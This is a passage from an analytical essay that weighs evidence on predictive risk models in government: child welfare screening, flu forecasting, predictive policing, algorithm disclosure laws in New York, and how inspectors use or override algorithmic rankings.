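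This is a serious warning against automating the decision, but it doesn't show that the tool made things worse. The county never based decisions on the score alone, and under the simulated rule 58 percent of all the children would have been investigated, though only 26 percent scored high enough for the county's own mandatory category. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so on these figures it hardly changed. Stapleton and colleagues also withdrew their finding that the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff. With corrected data from the county, it was 2 points less accurate, and they concluded that neither result settles which is more accurate.

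Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Most of the change was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or 65 percent. This makes sense because the county investigates most of these reports by default, which leaves less room for one screener to be stricter than another.

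They also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. They used abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison group, so a general change in how the county treated Black families should not explain the drop. But the estimate is imprecise (significant only at the 10 percent level), and the overall gap in investigations widened again in later years. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives reductions of 83 percent for high-risk investigations and 73 percent for removals, but these apparently come from an earlier version of the research, so the published figures of 65 and 48 percent are preferable.

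The county doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap by overlooking children in danger. Cases in which staff screened out a report and the child entered foster care within six months became 22 percent less common for white children and 11 percent less common for Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care fell by 4 percent for both groups. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, though, and they again use foster care as a proxy for harm.

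There is also some evidence that the staff used their own judgment. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases.

### Randomized trials

Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in a randomized trial, which Allegheny has not done. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomized whether a score was available for each household, covering 4,681 reported children in the Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. Unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered an investigation by default.

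The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer later hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a 43 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers detected no effect on new reports or removals, but the trial was too small to show much about removals.

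The teams investigated more of the children who later ended up in hospital and fewer of those who didn't. They did not do this by simply following the score, since they investigated no more children overall than before, and no more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed. They also estimate that staff with the score did better than the score would have done alone. These findings are good evidence for Goldsmith's rule about judgment, but they don't support removing a child whenever the score reaches a given number.

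The trial is much less informative about race. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were far more likely to investigate Black children than other children, and with the tool the difference largely disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

Eiermann and colleagues studied how staff use such scores by transcribing discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, soon after the county introduced its tool. Some teams had access to a score and some did not. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to the past or missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. If this is typical, a tool's recommendations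 change too few decisions to do much good, or to do much harm through blind obedience.

In a third study, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomized trial with 4,752 reports in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer attention. Using the score increased both services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

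Fewer later reports would be good news if they mean that children were safer. But part of the drop may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer at home, where a neighbor might have noticed a problem and reported it. The agencies in Teixeira and Boyas's review had also feared extra placements like these. The placements may have been the right decisions, but the families concerned would want more evidence of that than a drop in reports.

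### Abandoned projects and new federal money

Los Angeles County tried a tool called AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment) and ended it in the spring of 2017, the same year that Goldsmith praised Allegheny. In *Using Data to Improve Children's Lives*, Laura Adler reports that critics said AURA produced false positives and reproduced racial bias. Goldsmith's own program, Data-Smart City Solutions, published her article, which is a fair warning about this use of prediction, though Adler doesn't say how many of AURA's flags were wrong. A high share of wrong flags would not by itself have made AURA worse than the model in the hypothetical, where 86 percent of flags are wrong.

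California later dropped a model too. According to NCCPR (2022), a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, the state's social services department concluded that a model from Putnam-Hornstein's team overlooked threats to safety and risked worsening racial bias. NCCPR fiercely opposes these tools, but it was summarizing reporting by The Imprint, a news site that covers child welfare. Putnam-Hornstein was also involved in Allegheny, so an experienced team and a good result in one place don't guarantee a good model in another.

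The federal government is now encouraging more child welfare agencies to try predictive models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, which oversees child welfare funding, recommends these models over the manual checklists that most agencies use and describes the checklists as slow and barely predictive. The Administration has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for pilots. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that officials also hope to identify low-risk families who don't need to be in the system.

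According to the brief, research shows potential to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. The Colorado and Northampton trials reasonably support the claim about safety, but the evidence on disparities is much weaker and comes mainly from the before-and-after study in Allegheny. None of these studies tested what happens when an agency copies the score without the rest of Allegheny's system, which includes two decades of linked records and supervisors who have time to review a decision.

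A better score also won't help a family whose main problem is money. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* cites a United Nations report that more than 75 percent of children who enter foster care in the United States do so over allegations of neglect, which often stem from poverty, such as unstable housing or too little food. A model can correctly predict that such a child will end up in care, but the useful response may be rent assistance, which the agency must have available.

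### Forecasting disease and patient risk

Public health forecasts often describe a whole population, so they carry less risk for any one person. Goldsmith and colleagues credit federal health agencies with using predictions to guide their warnings during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. They also suggest that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from people's searches, could help show where the disease was spreading before hospital visits rose.

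Their paper appeared in July 2016, almost a year after Google stopped publishing those estimates. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues had shown in the journal *Science* that the system overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, and that in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official one. Even official figures that were three weeks old matched current flu levels better than the system's estimates did. News coverage can make healthy people search for flu, and Google kept changing how its search engine worked, so the old link between searches and illness did not hold.

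The official figures exposed the mistake. An agency that removes a child on a wrong prediction has no similar way to discover its error, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

The examples involving individual patients look more promising, largely because flagged patients get extra care. Goldsmith and colleagues describe the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict from insurance claims which patients would return to hospital, so that staff could give them more help with their discharge plans. With the numbers from the hypothetical above, a hospital would make 980 unnecessary follow-up calls to reach 160 patients who needed one, which many hospitals would accept. In another project, IBM and a Canadian university used readings from monitors on premature babies to predict dangerous infections nearly a day before doctors would have noticed them.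 Missing an infection that can kill a baby is worse than the unneeded test or course of antibiotics that a false alarm might cause.

Other examples need more caution. Microsoft researchers looked for signs of severe postpartum depression in women's online habits and posts. A new mother might welcome an offer of help, but she may see it differently if the same prediction could reach a child protection agency. Goldsmith and colleagues say the privacy implications need careful thought.

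They are less careful about Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. They propose using data on beneficiaries to "predictively tailor eligibility and coverage plans", hoping to insure more people for the same money. But if a model helps to decide who is eligible, people can also lose their insurance because of it, and a false positive can leave a sick person without treatment.

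## Bias, public disclosure and staff judgment

Goldsmith has warned about biased data for about a decade, though usually in a sentence or two. In his *Government Technology* column *Why Government Managers Need to Know About Machine Learning*, from around the end of 2015, he wrote that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and adjusts as it gets more, may amplify the flaws in data "rife with errors or biases". He relied on data scientists who understand the social issues and managers who understand how the models work to prevent this.

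To see how arrest records can amplify bias, suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug possession, and each patrol makes five arrests a month wherever it goes. With six patrols in the first neighborhood and four in the second, the records show 30 arrests and 20. If the police department concludes that the first neighborhood has more crime and moves a patrol there, the next month's records show 35 and 15. The new records seem to confirm the decision, and the gap grows each time the department responds by moving another patrol.

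Chris Bousquet, then a writer for Goldsmith's program, reports in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Algorithmic Fairness* that the company behind HunchLab, software that predicts where crime will happen, gave less weight to drug and nuisance arrests. Police prejudice affects records of those arrests much more than records of burglaries or homicides.

Goldsmith is more interested in using such records to find bias among staff. His column suggested that machine learning could search body-camera footage and police reports for signs that an officer may become too aggressive, so supervisors could step in early. In Data-Smart City Pod's *The Promise and Peril of AI in Criminal Justice Systems*, he later proposed analyzing officers' written reports and dispatches to improve training. A prejudiced report is better evidence about the officer who wrote it than about the neighborhood it describes. But serious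 police violence is rare, so many flagged officers would be false positives, and extra training would be fairer than discipline.

In the 2026 mailbag episode from Data-Smart City Solutions, Goldsmith called privacy, security and algorithmic bias "really serious issues" but said he does not specialize in them. He spends his time on the benefits of AI and reminds people that others are working on the risks. The benefits and risks are hard to separate in practice, because a city's choice of data and of the outcome to predict largely determines both how useful a model is and whom it treats unfairly.

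### Predictive policing in Shreveport

Goldsmith's writing on predictive policing, which uses past data to decide where to send officers, became more cautious between 2016 and 2018. In their 2016 paper, Goldsmith and colleagues described an experiment by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana. They called its result inconclusive, but added that police in the areas with the predictive model spent 6 to 10 percent less on labor "for the same results" and cut property crime by 35 percent in the first four months. In CityLab's *The Right Way to Regulate Algorithms* (2018), Goldsmith and Bousquet wrote that the Shreveport study had found no measurable effect on crime.

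The 2018 summary is closer to the evaluation, which Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood carried out for the research institute RAND. Six districts took part in 2012, all with overtime money for special operations against property crime. Three districts, chosen at random within matched pairs, received maps of the blocks where a model predicted such crimes. The other three sent officers to places where such crimes had recently occurred. The experiment therefore tested whether prediction works better than a map of recent crimes, which is a harder test than comparing it with ordinary patrols.

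*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) reports no statistical evidence that crime fell. With only three pairs of districts, only a very large effect would have been convincing. Even if the maps were useless, the districts that had them would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. The 35 percent figure covers only the early months, and choosing a favorable stretch of a small experiment makes a lucky result more likely. The experiment was also too small to show that the results were the same, which weakens the claim about labor costs.

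### Four things to publish

Goldsmith and Bousquet also worried about secrecy. The New York Police Department tested HunchLab for 45 days in 2015, tried other companies' products and then designed its own system. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, had to sue to get parts of the department's correspondence with the companies. Even then, the public knew little about whether the system worked or used tainted data. Opponents argued that a system using arrest records would send officers back to low-income neighborhoods where they had once been more likely to arrest Black children for possession. Goldsmith and Bousquet did not settle that argument, but they wrote that mistrust would continue without more public information, even if the algorithms improved policing.

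They proposed that cities disclose four things about an algorithm. Suppose a city has 10,000 rental buildings and enough inspectors for 2,000 visits a year, and it builds a model to find blocked fire exits. It would publish:

- its purpose, which is to find more blocked exits and not to collect more fines, so that residents know how to judge the results;
- the data and the reason for using each kind, such as past inspections, the age of the building, unpaid taxes and 311 complaints (a reader could then object that some neighborhoods rarely call 311);
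- the method, for example that analysts fitted a logistic regression to four years of inspections, tested it on a fifth, and send inspectors to the buildings with the highest scores;
- the performance, for example that 2,000 visits found 200 blocked exits under the old schedule and 360 with the model, which leaves 1,640 false positives.

Goldsmith and Bousquet did not ask cities to publish source code. They thought that publishing it could help attackers, that companies often own the code, and that most residents could not use it. Most residents indeed could not, but a few experts can find mistakes on everyone's behalf. In his own article, Bousquet gave an example from Harvard researcher Berk Ustun. After the news organization ProPublica got the code for a New York crime lab's DNA analysis tool unsealed, programmers were discussing its flaws on a public forum within a day.

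Chicago's restaurant model is an even better argument for publishing code, because residents would have learned from the four disclosures that the model included the inspector as a factor, but not how much weight that factor had. If a company won't release its code, the city could at least publish the weight of each factor and let an independent auditor see the code.

Goldsmith and Bousquet also worried that heavy reporting rules would drive agencies back to "old-fashioned intuitive decision-making". They largely answered this worry themselves: developers already discuss these matters in private, so the work is mostly writing them down. In the fire-exit example, the first three disclosures would fit on a page. The fourth takes more effort because the city has to know how well its old schedule worked, but it needs that information anyway to decide whether to keep the model.

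### What New York requires

The CityLab article was partly a response to a bill that James Vacca, a New York City Council member, introduced in 2017. The city compromised by creating a task force to recommend transparency measures to the mayor. The task force, which could only advise, reported in November 2019, and binding rules came later.

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The city's Office of Technology & Innovation (2026) released the fourth annual report in March, covering a record number of agencies and tools, but the City Council considers compliance inconsistent, according to Government Technology.

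In November 2025 the Council unanimously passed three more bills, together called the GUARD Act. City & State New York (2025) counted this as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), one bill creates an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate public complaints. Another sets citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before agencies start using them.

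Independent evaluation goes beyond the four disclosures, which rely on the agency and its vendors to report on their own work. Goldsmith has since become more doubtful that disclosure alone is enough. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, warn that public lists of algorithms are usually voluntary, often leave out policing and fraud detection, and rarely give residents a way to object. New York has addressed voluntary reporting and the lack of a way to object, at least on paper. A good test of the new office will be whether residents can learn more about the police department's predictions than the Brennan Center learned by suing.

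### Better than what?

Every model will make some mistakes, and Goldsmith would compare them with the mistakes the city was already making. In the mailbag episode, he recalled an effort in New York to send fewer ambulances to calls that didn't need one, so that crews could reach people who needed a defibrillator within minutes. He said a change like that will help many people, but "you're going to hurt somebody". If a city has publicly measured its old system, it can apologize for a serious mistake and also show how many lives the change saved, 400 in his illustration.

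This is the right place to start, because a complaint queue also leaves people in danger, and no one publicizes those cases. Bousquet makes a similar argument but adds that outperforming a bad process is not enough. He also reports that two Harvard researchers think cities often have no baseline for comparison.

A better average can also hide worse treatment of one group. Suppose the 10,000 buildings in the fire-exit example are split evenly between two districts, North and South, and each district has 500 blocked exits. Under the old schedule, inspectors made 1,000 visits to each district and found 100 blocked exits in each. The model learned partly from complaints, and people in North complain more. Using the model, inspectors make 1,600 visits to North and find 320 blocked exits, but they make only 400 visits to South and find 40. The city can truthfully announce that inspectors found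 80 percent more blocked exits overall, although they found 60 fewer in South than under the old schedule.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, found that proposals to use big data to target food inspections would move enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas. Restaurant owners there might welcome fewer fines, but their customers would have less protection.

The city in the example could keep 1,000 visits in each district and use the model only to choose buildings within it. It would then find at least 200 blocked exits in North, since buildings at the top of the list should be at least as likely to have them as the rest, and about 100 in South. That is 60 fewer in total than the unrestricted list finds, but 50 percent more than the old schedule found, and neither district is worse off than under that schedule. Whether fairness between districts justifies missing 60 blocked exits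 is a political decision. Residents can take part in that decision only if the city publishes results by neighborhood, which Goldsmith and Bousquet's fourth disclosure should have required.

The comparison also has to continue after the model is in use. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) describes a trial in Hangzhou, China, in which the AI-guided plan assigned no inspections to fresh food stores because their predicted risk was very low. If that prediction was wrong, inspectors following the plan would never find out. A city can avoid this by choosing a small share of its visits at random, which would also keep its baseline up to date.

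### Accountable discretion

Public results show how well the whole system works, but not how one inspector treats a restaurant owner or tenant. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that its harms depend on the organization using it. Goldsmith's proposals for staff address how the organization uses the algorithm.

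In *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* (Government Technology, 2015), Goldsmith complained that health inspectors had to follow checklists even when a rule did not serve public health. He wanted them to make "documented exceptions", an idea he took from the law professor William Simon. An inspector would depart from a rule that didn't fit the case and record what she did instead. The 2016 paper explained that governments had been so strict because they could not tell honest discretion from corruption and therefore limited both.

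Goldsmith and his Harvard colleague Juncheng Yang call the arrangement accountable discretion, a phrase they trace to Goldsmith's 2014 work with Crawford. More freedom for staff usually makes oversight harder, because decisions that all follow the same rule are easier to audit. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can allow more freedom and more oversight together. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and they call for experiments to test the argument.

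Goldsmith gave an example of accountable discretion in *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, published by Vital City in May 2026. When he was deputy mayor, a restaurant owner in Queens complained to him about a fine for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while making pizzas. With this approach, the inspector would see on arrival that the kitchen was otherwise clean and that this was a first offense. She could give a warning and advice instead of a fine, and the system would record who made the decision and why. Her supervisor would compare her record with those of other inspectors, and residents would have a simple way to challenge a decision.

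However, the city's data has to include the warning as a violation. If the inspection results omit it, the next model will predict that the restaurants the inspector visits are safe.

Supervisors also need enough cases before they draw conclusions. Goldsmith suggests a coaching conversation when one inspector issues warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods. Suppose 30 inspectors are all equally likely to give a warning, on 10 percent of visits. After 20 visits each, about four will have reached twice that rate by luck. After 100 visits each, the chance that any of them will have reached it is only about 6 percent. Checking whether fines depend on the owner's race takes even longer, because it divides each inspector's visits into smaller groups.

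An appeal works best for someone who has received a decision. A restaurant owner who is fined knows about the fine and can dispute it, but a tenant in a building with a low risk score may never find out that inspectors went elsewhere. The city would therefore have to let residents look up a building's place in the queue or request a visit.

In the Vital City essay, Goldsmith warns that agencies may monitor their staff too closely and that managers may "rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm suggests". He told Harvard Kennedy School that AI oversight "cannot become surveillance" and called for clear limits on monitoring, but did not say what those limits should be. In 2016 he and his co-authors were keener on tracking. They recommended using data on exactly where employees work during the day, and on how many infractions inspectors issue and to whom, to find people who stand out.

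There is some evidence that close tracking of staff can backfire. Goldsmith and Yang cite research on Brazil's environmental police, whose commanders could follow officers through GPS and digital dashboards, and warn that officers may lose trust in technology they see as a means of control. In another study they cite, legal professionals resisted oversight by stalling and by obscuring data. Such resistance would be a serious problem for an agency that trains a model on its inspectors' notes. In New York, the City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

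### When inspectors can ignore the list

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in a large, unnamed US city that tested how inspectors use a ranking they are free to override. In February and March 2016, each inspector first ranked the restaurants she intended to visit. The city added restaurants from two other lists, one based on average past violations and the other on a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. It shuffled the restaurants together and asked inspectors to work down the combined list, without telling them that algorithms had chosen some of the restaurants.

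The restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points. Those ranked highly by either algorithm averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one additional serious problem such as poor refrigeration. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the inspectors had good reasons, such as shorter trips, restaurants that were more overdue for inspection or more serious violations, and found little evidence of any. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concludes that inspectors were partly considering other goals, but that this did not improve the results.

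The pilot was small, and inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The comparison therefore depends on which ones they chose to visit, although Glaeser and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. The pilot also tested only part of Goldsmith's proposal. Inspectors had discretion over the list, but the study does not describe any requirement to explain skipped restaurants or any review of those choices. Still, the results cast doubt on his assumption that experienced staff with better information will make better decisions. The simple average also did about as well as the Yelp model, so a city may gain more by getting inspectors to use a basic list than by buying a sophisticated one.

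Research on bail decisions suggests that only some people use discretion well. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. This supports Goldsmith's idea of reviewing patterns across staff, as long as supervisors check how the decisions turned out and not just who departs from the norm. The kind of case probably matters too, since staff in the Colorado child welfare trial seem to have done better than the score alone would have.

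Staff may accept an algorithm's advice without question less often than Goldsmith fears. Snow interviewed frontline public workers for *From Satisficing to Artificing* and found that they most often combined the advice with their own judgment. Next most often they ignored it, and they rarely deferred to it.

Following an algorithm's advice unevenly can also be unfair. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail made judges more lenient, apparently because the recommendations shielded them from blame if a defendant committed another crime. But judges differed in how often they followed the recommendations, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score grew, which an audit of the algorithm alone would not have detected.

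A city that adopts accountable discretion should check inspectors' overrides as well as the model. It could have inspectors follow the model's ranked list by default, ask for a one-line reason whenever they skip a restaurant, and send a colleague to a random sample of those skipped. If the colleague finds few violations at the restaurants an inspector skipped, the inspector probably had information that the model lacked.
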